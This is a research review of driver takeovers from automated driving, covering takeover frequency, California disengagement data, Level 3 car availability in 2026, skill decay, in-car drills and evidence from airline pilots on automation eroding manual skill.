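| Körber and colleagues | Older and younger | Gains from the first to the third takeover in each group |
| Clark and Feng | Older and younger | Averages; Clark's thesis also looked for improvement in each group and found none |
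| *Age-related differences in takeover performance* | Older and younger | Averages |
| *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* | Older and younger | Averages |
| *Highly automated driving* | Drivers with different abilities | One critical takeover each |
| Dai and colleagues | Novice and experienced | Averages |
| Larsson and colleagues | Users and non-users of cruise control | Delay caused by the system in each group, not change over repetitions |
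| Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues | Users and non-users of cruise control | Collision risk with and without the system |

Only the comparison by Körber and colleagues directly addresses whether groups learn at different rates, and it covers three takeovers in one session. Whether driving experience or earlier use of driver assistance changes the learning remains an open question. Researchers could recruit users and non-users of partial automation with similar ages and annual mileages, and give each person several Level 3 takeovers with different hazards. They could then end with an automation failure that comes without a takeover request, to test whether the users' earlier experience had taught them to step in or to wait.

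## How often drivers are asked to take over on real roads

Drivers in takeover experiments often receive several requests an hour. On real roads, a routine handover may happen on every motorway trip, but an urgent takeover only once in several years. Mercedes and BMW have both sold Level 3 cars to private buyers, but neither seems to have published how often those cars issued takeover requests. The existing counts come from Level 2 drivers and professional test drivers, so any figure for Level 3 owners is an estimate.

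### Routine and urgent takeovers

Liang and colleagues classify a takeover as low urgency if no collision is foreseeable or the driver has at least 15 seconds, medium if the driver has 8 to 15 seconds, and high if the driver has 8 seconds or less. According to EVMagz, Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, gave drivers 10 seconds to take over. That is medium urgency by time alone, although many such requests would have involved no hazard.

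The number of routine handovers depends on the conditions in which a system works. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), on selected highways, in good weather and behind another vehicle. A system with such narrow limits probably has to hand back control whenever a traffic jam clears, so the driver could be asked to take over several times on one trip through heavy traffic. A system that works at full motorway speed might need only one handover, at the exit.

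Suppose a commuter makes 500 motorway trips a year, with one routine handover on each, and has one urgent takeover every five years. That makes 2,500 routine handovers for every urgent takeover. The table compares these assumed rates with how often takeovers occur in some experiments.

| Setting | Time between requests |
|---|---|
| Eriksson and Stanton's simulator experiment | 30–45 seconds |
| Clark and Feng's simulator experiment | About 2 minutes |
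| Dutch driving assessors on the road | About 7 minutes |
| Commuter's routine handovers (assumed) | Two per working day |
| Commuter's urgent takeovers (assumed) | 5 years |

Each driver in Clark and Feng's study received 12 requests, all highly urgent by the bands above. The commuter would need 60 years to experience that many. The six-session simulator study was closer to everyday use, but it included no very critical situations.

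### Takeovers in Level 2 cars

Wang and Zhou recorded an average of 45 takeovers per driver in Level 2 cars. Calculating a takeover rate would also require the distance each driver covered with the system on. Wang and Zhou excluded 62% of the takeovers as ordinary manoeuvres, such as turns, which had little to do with the system's limits. That leaves about 17 per driver, some of which may have been for comfort, such as when the car followed too closely for the driver's liking.

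The number of takeover requests would also be a poor measure of danger in Level 2 cars, because a request can come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. For a driver who is not already watching the road, a request that late is little better than no request.

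### Disengagements in California's test fleets

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, in which control passes from the automation to the test driver. Dixit, Chand and Nair (*Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016) analysed the first reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* gives a later rate for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project. The last column of the table applies each rate to a driver who covers 5,000 miles a year with the automation on.

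| Test fleet | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Disengagements in 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes, 2014–15 | 980 | 4,900 |
| Google, 2014–15 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Google, end of that period | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and only part of this difference reflects how good the cars were. Companies run these tests to gather data, so they have reason to seek out difficult situations. They also counted takeovers differently. When a test driver chose to take over, Google reported it only if safety required it, which lowered its total.

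Those safety-related decisions are the best available clue to how often urgent takeovers occur. Google reported 69 of them in 424,331 miles and concluded from simulations that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not stepped in. That is about one every 32,600 miles, so a driver covering 5,000 automated miles a year would have to prevent a collision about once every six and a half years. If all 69 are counted, the same driver would have an urgent takeover about every 15 months.

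These estimates come from prototypes more than ten years old, and the test drivers stepped in without waiting for a request. In a Level 3 car, the owner might have been reading and noticed nothing. A newer car might also avoid many of the 13 collisions by itself.

Very few disengagements lead to a crash. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* describes a database of 5,326 disengagements, most of which did not lead to an accident. Later work by Boggs and colleagues, summarised in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or about 1,300 disengagements for every crash. Boggs and colleagues stress the need to separate disengagements started by the automation from those started by the human.

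In the Google and Mercedes data, months with more automatic disengagements per mile also tended to have more manual ones (a correlation of 0.73). Dixit and colleagues conclude that drivers who have experienced more failures trust the car less and step in more often. But difficult roads or immature software would increase both kinds of disengagement even if drivers' trust stayed the same.

### Why test drivers' times do not describe owners

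The 1,143 real-car takeovers that Liang and colleagues cite almost certainly come from test fleets. Companies report takeover times from test fleets to California, and the lowest of the four manufacturers' averages matches the 0.83 seconds that Dixit and colleagues calculated for Google.

Google's test drivers had formal training in which they had to prove their skills in challenging conditions, including a rain simulator. They stayed constantly alert and had instructions to take control as often as they felt necessary, so their job was in effect to supervise a Level 2 car. An owner watching a film in a Level 3 car has not had this training.

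The test drivers' figures are also of little use for judging motorways, where Level 3 systems work. Of the 652 system failures for which Google and Mercedes gave exact reaction times, only 13 happened on highways. Reaction times in those 13 averaged 1.00 seconds, compared with 0.83 on city streets, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Some responses were slow even among professionals. The Mercedes times averaged 0.84 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.90, which is only possible if a few drivers took much longer than the rest.

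Dixit and colleagues expect owners to respond more slowly than test drivers. They cite earlier research in which people took 0.82 seconds to brake in a test vehicle and about 0.27 seconds longer in their own car. Adding the same delay to the test fleets' average gives 1.1 seconds. This estimate is probably far too low for a Level 3 owner, because the people in the braking research were already driving.

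Test drivers took longer to react as their fleets covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. But the cars improved over the same months, so the drivers may have had less reason to stay alert. The analysis also did not follow individual drivers.

A simulator experiment shows how differently untrained people can perform. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) told 40 people to watch the road and warned them that the car might ask them to take over. The request came as the car was entering an S-shaped bend. Drivers unintentionally left the lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful.

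At 55 mph, drivers strayed up to 3 feet from the centre of the lane on average, and at 65 mph up to 6.5 feet. Favaro and colleagues chose a demanding place for the takeover request, so the 69% figure is not an estimate for ordinary roads. But the drivers were attentive and forewarned, so they were better prepared than many Level 3 owners would be.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few private drivers can now buy a Level 3 car, since Mercedes and BMW have dropped the option from their flagships. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that Mercedes has also removed the option, which had cost 5,000 to 9,000 euros in Germany, from the revised EQS. BMW blames weak demand but is still developing the technology, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system before selling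 it, 快科技 also reports. Cars already sold with the option are presumably still in use.

Accounts of Mercedes's next step conflict. Company representatives told WardsAuto that engineers were working on a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. But in November 2026, Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that the company planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars arriving only after 2030. Burzer's statement appears to be more recent. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that Mercedes is meanwhile promoting a Level 2 system, which some Californian owners can try from December 2026.

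China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). China.com reports that the first approvals went to the carmakers Changan and BAIC. It is unclear whether private owners can use these cars in Level 3 mode.

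Other companies in China are still testing. In October 2026, Volkswagen received a permit for road tests in Hefei, and it plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in the second half of 2027 (Carscoops, *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*). BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A system that works at that speed could cover whole motorway trips instead of only traffic jams. Drivers would then have fewer routine handovers per hour, but less time to deal with a hazard at any given distance.

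General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers look away from the road on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, and later on its best-selling SUVs and pickups. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, writes that the system will start on highways and that earlier reports expected drivers to take over for off-ramps. GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label and says the company wants a car that can operate safely without continuous supervision. If GM succeeds, its customers will make routine takeovers on most trips and hardly any urgent ones.

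Level 2 is far more common than any of this. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 34.2% of new passenger cars in China had even an advanced form of it, Navigate on Autopilot. For now, most drivers who take over from automation are supposed to have been watching the road while it was on.

### How many urgent takeovers are a driver's first

The rarer urgent takeovers are, the more of them happen to drivers who have never had one. Suppose they arrive at random, at a constant rate of *r* per driver per year. Over *T* years, a driver can expect *rT* of them. The chance of having none is e^(−*rT*), so the chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−*rT*). Each driver who has any has exactly one first, which gives:

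Share that are firsts = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

If 1,000 drivers average one urgent takeover each every five years (*r* = 0.2), they will have about 1,000 in that time. About 632 of the drivers will have at least one, so about 63% of the takeovers will be a driver's first.

The table shows the result for other rates over the same five years. All the rates are assumptions. At 5,000 automated miles a year, the estimates from Google's test fleet run from about 0.15 to 0.8.

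| Assumed urgent takeovers per driver per year | Drivers with none in five years | Share that are firsts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 37% |
| 2 | Less than 0.01% | 10% |

Making the car better reduces the total number of urgent takeovers by a much larger percentage than the number of first urgent takeovers. If the rate falls from 2 a year per driver to 0.2, the 1,000 drivers have 1,000 urgent takeovers in five years instead of 10,000, a drop of 90%. But the number of drivers who have a first one falls only from 1,000 to 632, or 37%. Most of the takeovers that disappear would have happened to drivers who had already had at least one.

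### New owners, shared cars and software updates

New owners raise the share of urgent takeovers that are a driver's first, because they have had less time to experience one. At a rate of 0.2 urgent takeovers a year, 91% of those in a driver's first year are firsts. The five-year figure of 63% also applies to a fleet of constant size in which a newcomer replaces each driver after five years. The share is higher in a fast-growing fleet, because more of the drivers are in their first year. GM would have such a fleet if it brought its system to its best-selling models.

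Sharing a car has a similar effect. If two people split the driving equally, each has half as many urgent takeovers, and the proportion of urgent takeovers over five years that are a driver's first rises from 63% to 79%. But owners who keep using automation in their next car may bring their experience with them. For a sole driver over ten years, the proportion falls to 43%.

Differences between drivers lower the share of urgent takeovers that are a driver's first, because some people have most of the takeovers and soon stop being beginners. Suppose half the drivers have 0.04 urgent takeovers a year and the other half have 0.36, perhaps because their commute passes a difficult junction. The average is still 0.2, but only 51% of the takeovers over five years are firsts. Clusters of urgent takeovers, for example during a snowy winter, would lower the share in the same way.

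A software update can make a driver's experience of earlier takeovers less useful. If a yearly update changed the car's behaviour so much that earlier takeovers were no help, the count would restart each year, and the share of urgent takeovers that are firsts would be 91% instead of 63%. Few updates would do that, since the pedals stay where they are and the tone probably sounds the same. An update can also change how often urgent takeovers happen. Fixing a fault makes them rarer and so raises the share of firsts, while extending the system to new roads may expose drivers to hazards they have never had to take over for.

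The formula counts a driver as permanently experienced after one urgent takeover. But a driver whose only urgent takeover was four years ago may have forgotten much of what they learned, so the share of drivers who are unprepared could be much larger than the share having their first urgent takeover.

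## How quickly takeover skill fades and what keeps it up

How much an urgent takeover still helps a driver years later depends on retention, which is the part of a learned improvement that remains after a period without practice. For takeover time, the formula is:

Retention = (first time − retest time) / (first time − time at the end of practice)

Suppose a driver takes over in 4.0 seconds at the first request, 2.5 seconds after some practice and 3.1 seconds a year later. The driver has kept 0.9 of the 1.5 seconds gained, so retention is 60%.

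### Movements, understanding and readiness

The movements of a takeover probably fade least, because routine handovers keep them in use even if urgent takeovers are years apart.

Drivers tend to forget system limits that they never encounter. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* reports this pattern, as does a related thesis based on a driving simulator, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Encountering limits seems to improve understanding. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) exposed drivers to situations at the edge of what adaptive cruise control can handle, and their understanding improved over four simulator sessions. A morning handover at an exit therefore reminds the driver of that limit, but not of limits the handover doesn't involve, such as white trucks.

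Drivers may keep expecting a takeover request for only minutes. In simulator experiments by Kraus and colleagues, trust recovered from an unexplained malfunction after one uneventful overtaking manoeuvre. Trust and expectancy differ, but a driver who trusts the system again probably does not expect another failure.

Researchers could separate these changes by retesting drivers in three ways. They could time the driver's movements in a parked car, ask about the system's limits, and then issue a single takeover request without warning during a long drive. A driver who did well on the first two tests but poorly on the third would mainly have lost readiness.

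### How fast other skills fade

Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled results from 53 articles that tested people before and after a period without practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports their results and repeats the analysis with studies from the same period, including only skills that involve physical movement. The table gives the average losses in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation would take an average performer to what was the 16th percentile when training ended.

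| Time without practice | Loss, all skills (1998) | Number of results | Loss in accuracy, movement skills only | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | None | 3 | Included in next row | – |
| 1–7 days | 1.01 | 89 | 0.13 | 91 |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 | 13 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 | 19 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 | 33 | 0.71 | 67 |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 | 7 | 0.18 | 2 |
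| 181–365 days | 1.03 | 11 | 1.12 | 6 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 | 2.51 | 7 |

Tatel's text gives a slightly different figure, 1.40, for the 1998 loss after more than a year. With either figure, the losses do not rise steadily as the interval gets longer. People cannot forget more in two weeks than in two months, so the studies with different intervals must also have differed in their tasks or training.

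The results differ most for the first week, when the 1998 analysis found a loss of a full standard deviation and Tatel found hardly any. Tatel left out tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may forget quickly. But Tatel also left out visual search, which a driver needs to find hazards on the road after looking up from a screen. The 1998 figures may therefore be a better guide to that part of a takeover.

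*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, adds newer studies and estimates how long the original gains last. People lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without much use of the skill, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. On measures that combined the two, they lost half of their gain after 11 months.

These estimates average results from very different skills. In the thesis, interval length explained only 14% of the variation between results for accuracy and 5% for speed. Only 14 of the 493 intervals were longer than a year.

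Skills for rare emergencies may fade particularly badly. Tatel cites a 2014 finding that only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. Life support has more steps to remember than a takeover, but both are responses people may not need for years after learning them.

### Which of these skills a takeover resembles

Arthur and colleagues found that accuracy faded much more than speed, with average losses of 1.02 and 0.33 standard deviations. Losses were almost the same for natural and artificial tasks (0.93 and 0.98). Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also cite them as finding that skill fades faster on mental tasks than on physical ones.

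Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, links greater skill loss to longer disuse, heavier mental demands and "closed-loop" tasks. In this research, a closed-loop task has a clear start and end, like a pre-flight check, while an open-loop task is continuous, like steering.

A takeover involves tasks from several of these categories. Reaching for the wheel is a physical task with a definite end, and is usually measured by speed. Checking the mirrors is also a short sequence, but the driver has to remember to do it and understand what the mirrors show. Working out which lane is safe is a mental task that depends on accuracy. Steering round the obstacle is continuous and physical, and most drivers practise steering whenever they drive manually.

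If takeovers follow the general pattern, takeover quality should worsen sooner than takeover time. After a year, a driver might still grab the wheel promptly but no longer check the blind spot. An experiment that measured only the time to the first control input would then overestimate retention.

People usually relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, but in studies of relearning they could not immediately match their old performance. Tatel describes one such study, in which Swift, an early psychologist, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained. Faster relearning is little help in an urgent takeover, because the driver has to perform well on the first attempt after the break.

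### A retest after one week

Takeover experiments that bring people back after a break usually do so within days. In the German road experiment, for example, drivers improved over three consecutive days, so their gains apparently lasted overnight.

*Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, 2021) tested drivers on days 1, 4 and 11, with a week between the last two sessions. The experiment used a simulator at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and produced usable data from 43 drivers. They played Tetris while the car drove, then took over because of roadworks, a broken-down car or a car cutting in. Every driver faced all three situations in each session.

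Two groups learned to calm down when the takeover request came, check the traffic carefully, and then take over smoothly. One group trained once a day on days 2, 3 and 4, the other trained three times on day 4, and a third group had no training. The training used different situations from the tests.

| Measure | Change over the three tests | Change over the final week |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Slightly faster, not significant | No significant loss |
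| Keeping a steady position in the lane | Better | No significant loss |
| Largest steering angle | Smaller | No significant loss |
| Keeping a steady speed | Worse | No significant change |

Yao concludes that drivers can generally maintain their takeover performance for a week. Takeover time is weak evidence for this because the drivers had hardly become faster, so they had little improvement to lose. Lane-keeping is better evidence because it clearly improved between the first two tests.

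The experiment provides less evidence about whether the effect of the training itself lasted. The untrained drivers also improved, and the trained groups did not improve detectably more on any measure. The trained groups made smaller steering movements than the untrained group, but that comparison averages all three tests, including the one before training. Yao suggests that drivers learned so much from repeating the same test situations that this hid the effect of the training.

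The repetition also makes the one-week result hard to apply to real roads. By day 11, even the untrained drivers had dealt with each hazard twice and knew that a request would come. They may have remembered the scenes rather than kept a general skill.

Owners could also go much longer than one week between urgent takeovers. For a driver who has one every five years on average, the typical wait would be about 260 times as long. If these takeovers came at random and the 13-month estimate for speed applied to them, only about a fifth would come before the driver had lost half the gain from the last one. That estimate comes from other skills, and is used here because a retest after seven days cannot show how much skill remains after a year.

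A better experiment would retest separate groups after a week, three months and a year, and compare them with drivers who had no previous practice. Each person would come back only once, because every retest is also practice. For the same reason, only the first takeover of the retest should count. The researchers would also need to record how many routine handovers each driver had made in the meantime.

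### Returning control during the drive

One way to keep people ready is to give them back some of the work before anything goes wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. In three half-hour sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they were poor at noticing when the automation failed.

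One group of participants took over monitoring the engines from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The control groups never took the task back. After the automation resumed, both of the other groups detected significantly more of its failures than before.

Short periods of manual control may not improve how well people monitor automation afterwards. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave participants repeated five-minute periods of manual control, with about 20 minutes of automation between them. Participants detected more malfunctions during the manual periods, but the improvement did not carry over when the automation resumed. With only nine people in each condition, the experiment could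 have missed a modest carry-over.

Both experiments concern noticing a failure without an alert, so they are most relevant to Level 2 cars and to silent failures. In *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea with takeover requests. They had 88 BMW employees do a task that required constant attention to symbols on a display. Half saw the symbols on the windscreen, close to the line of sight to the road, and the others saw them on a tablet near the gear lever.

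Some drivers in each half also received four non-urgent takeover requests during the ride and drove manually for 30 seconds after each one. The rest had uninterrupted automation. After 13 minutes, all drivers rounded a bend at 130 km/h and encountered two crashed vehicles 4.8 seconds ahead.

With both the windscreen display and the earlier requests, drivers switched off the automation 0.55 seconds sooner than those with neither, comparing medians. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in that time. The steering of drivers with both also varied 37% less. Drivers with only the display or only the earlier requests did not differ significantly from those with neither.

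All the drivers had practised the four non-urgent takeovers before the main ride, so the earlier requests helped because drivers had taken over recently, rather than because they had done it before. Some of the benefit may have come from drivers expecting a fifth request after four in 13 minutes. But that expectation should also have brought their hands to the wheel sooner, and the earlier requests had no detectable effect on that. Recent steering practice could explain why drivers who had the earlier requests steered more steadily.

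It is unclear whether the takeovers were safer. Eight drivers crashed, about evenly across the four conditions. The experiment also tested drivers minutes after their last takeover request, so it shows how to keep a driver ready during a trip rather than how to preserve the skill for months.

Even during a trip, manual driving does not always improve takeovers. Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness*, tested 115 people aged 20 to 70 on a 31-minute simulator drive. Some drove manually for ten minutes, then returned to automation for ten minutes before an urgent takeover request. By then, the manual driving no longer made them significantly less drowsy. It had no significant effect on how younger drivers responded, but older drivers who had driven manually were slower to steer and brake.

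Wu and colleagues advise against unnecessary switching for older drivers. The drivers in the BMW experiment averaged 31 years old, so its results do not contradict this advice. The experiments also differed in what drivers practised, since one long spell of manual driving gives much less practice at taking over than four short ones.

### Drills in the car

Drivers could do occasional drills to preserve a skill for months. Other professions already require recent practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules that require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. Reactor operators also practise specified abnormal events every year.

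A drill every three months would prevent most of the loss if takeover skill faded like other skills. If drivers lost half their gain in speed over 13 months and half their gain in accuracy over 6.5 months, both at a steady rate, they would lose about 12% of the speed gain and 23% of the accuracy gain between drills. The real losses might be larger, because Tatel's estimates include some loss almost immediately after practice.

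On a straight, dry and nearly empty stretch of motorway, the car could issue a takeover request as a drill, and the driver would check the mirrors, take over and drive for a minute. A commuter who already takes over every day would gain little from this. A simulated request on the screen of a parked car could instead include hazards that the driver has never encountered. The driver would choose the safe lane and then see an explanation of the correct answer. This would give less practice at steering, but drivers get that elsewhere.

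### What drills would cost

Annoyance at extra requests may be a smaller problem than it seems. In the BMW experiment, average satisfaction was above 1 on a scale from −2 to 2 in every condition. Extra requests went with higher satisfaction among drivers using the tablet, but lower satisfaction among those using the windscreen display. Extra requests with the windscreen display produced the best takeovers but had the lowest rating, 1.09. The participants were BMW employees on a single short ride, and owners who have paid for a car that lets them watch a film may be less patient.

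Drills on the road also add handovers, each with some risk. They reduce the total number of crashes only if:

Fall in crash risk per urgent takeover > drills per urgent takeover × crash risk per drill

Suppose a driver has a drill every three months and an urgent takeover every five years, or 20 drills for each urgent takeover. If the drills cut the chance of a crash in an urgent takeover from 10% to 8%, they prevent more crashes than they cause only if fewer than one drill in 1,000 causes a crash. With an urgent takeover every 20 years, the limit falls to one in 4,000. Drills on the road are therefore harder to justify in a car that needs fewer urgent takeovers, although its drivers would get the least practice without them. Drills on a carefully chosen stretch of road might well meet either limit, but in the study by Metz and colleagues, drivers made errors in more than half of the easy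 takeovers that experts rated.

The third drawback is that drivers may learn to treat real requests as tests. With 20 drills for every urgent takeover, 95% of urgent tones would be drills. One false alarm made drivers more watchful in the DEKRA test, but 20 could easily have the opposite effect. A separate sound for drills would avoid this confusion, but drivers would then get no practice recognising the real one.

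Running drills only while the car is parked would avoid both the added handovers and most of this confusion. The car could use its real urgent tone, and drivers would know that the same tone on the road was never a test. Because they would know a drill was coming, the drill could refresh their understanding and their choice of response but not prepare them for surprise. Researchers could test whether that is enough by giving one group of owners parked drills for a year and another group none, then presenting both with an unexpected hazard in a simulator.

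## Whether automation erodes manual driving skill

Drivers normally practise steering and braking by driving manually, and automation takes away some of that practice. Rehearsing takeovers on the screen of a parked car does not replace it. If manual skill fades from lack of practice, takeovers could get worse even among drivers who remember what a takeover request means.

Automation might affect manual driving on two timescales. An aftereffect is a change in driving in the minutes after an automated drive, such as following the next car too closely, and it can occur the first time someone uses the system. Lasting erosion of skill would build up over months or years and would be present even on days when the driver had not used automation. Researchers have measured aftereffects in drivers, but the best measurements of skill after long periods with little practice come from airline pilots.

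### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that automation erodes skill comes from the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, who wrote mainly about industrial plants. It has three premises:

1. Automation does the ordinary work, so the operator stops practising it.
2. Skills deteriorate without practice. In physical skills, the fine adjustments suffer most, meaning how large a correction to make and when to make it.
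3. The operator has to take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which may call for unusual actions.

Operators need more skill than usual when they take over, but they have less than usual. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. The out-of-practice operator also cannot easily tell whether the process is faulty or the last correction was wrong. A driver who turns the wheel too far after a takeover, then too far back, would have the same difficulty.

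Bainbridge applies the same argument to thinking skills. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn to apply it only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, whereas a driver taking over from automation has only seconds.

The argument implies that the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most training. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practice in a simulator. But the paper reports no experiment on how fast skills fade, and the second premise may hold for only some skills.

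### What pilots lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had once trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments, but only two still practised this at least sometimes, and none still practised navigating with the older radio beacons.

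The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, including none. The researchers also gave them faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. The table shows how often pilots made a significant error without the relevant automation.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Holding an assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding an assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
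| Holding an assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Comparing a faulty altimeter with the others | 5 of 16 pilots did not |

The first three tasks mostly require scanning the instruments and moving the controls. With the autopilot on, pilots missed four speed assignments and one altitude assignment out of 48, and the difference from hand-flying was not statistically significant. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a scored error.

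Almost all the pilots noticed that an instrument was wrong, but many did not work out the problem in time. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). One explanation is that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills in use, while those who stop following lose them. If that is right, a Level 3 driver is at greater risk of losing these skills than a Level 2 driver, because the Level 3 driver is allowed to stop following. But the correlation could also be due to some people concentrating less well in any cockpit.

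The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it did not measure a decline directly. The mental tasks may have been harder than the physical ones, and these pilots might have made more errors on them even before they used automation. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe gives stronger evidence about decline, because it trained pilots to a known standard and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft well, but mental skills such as remembering procedures had deteriorated significantly.

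### Fine control and recent practice

Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Finer measurements show that hand-flying suffers too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, including captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly a landing approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately, and fleet predicted accuracy better than any other variable. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or the time since flight school.

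*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier experiment by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues with 57 pilots, shows how large the gap can be by comparing the two groups likely to differ most.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
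| Average landings flown in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond the limits of a licence test | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers, but their typical deviation from the approach path was more than twice as large. That difference was highly significant, though the difference in how many pilots broke the licence limits could be due to chance. The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, either of which may have affected the results. The 2016 experiment largely deals with the age difference by including captains and first officers from both fleets, but long-haul and short-haul pilots still generally fly different aircraft.

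These results support Bainbridge's second premise, including the idea that fine adjustments deteriorate first. They are weaker evidence that automation causes the decline. Long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are longer, and they would get little landing practice even without an autopilot.

### The minutes after an automated drive

The most careful measurements of drivers cover a few minutes. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. The drivers played a game on a tablet while a hidden person steered the car. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, they received a takeover request. Five to seven seconds later, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a narrow path between traffic cones. Every driver completed both durations, after first driving through the cones manually.

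| Average | Manual driving | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left before the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Top speed | 64.7 km/h | 68.1 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| Peak forward acceleration | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

No drivers crashed, and they did not start steering any later after automation. They drove slightly faster and less smoothly, perhaps because the car slowed while they found the accelerator and they then hurried to catch up with the vehicle ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues call these effects mild. Sideways accelerations stayed well below the roughly 4 m/s² that marks an evasive manoeuvre.

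Even these small differences may not be due to automation. Drivers always did the manual run before the automated ones, so they knew the cones better by the time they took over and may have driven through them faster for that reason.

After the longer automated period, four drivers failed to switch the system off at the first attempt because they did not hold down two buttons for the required 0.6 seconds. Nobody failed after the short period. Average takeover time was 3.53 seconds after the long period and 2.91 seconds after the short one, but most of this gap disappears without those four drivers. They had forgotten how to use the controls or pressed them carelessly, which is different from losing the ability to drive.

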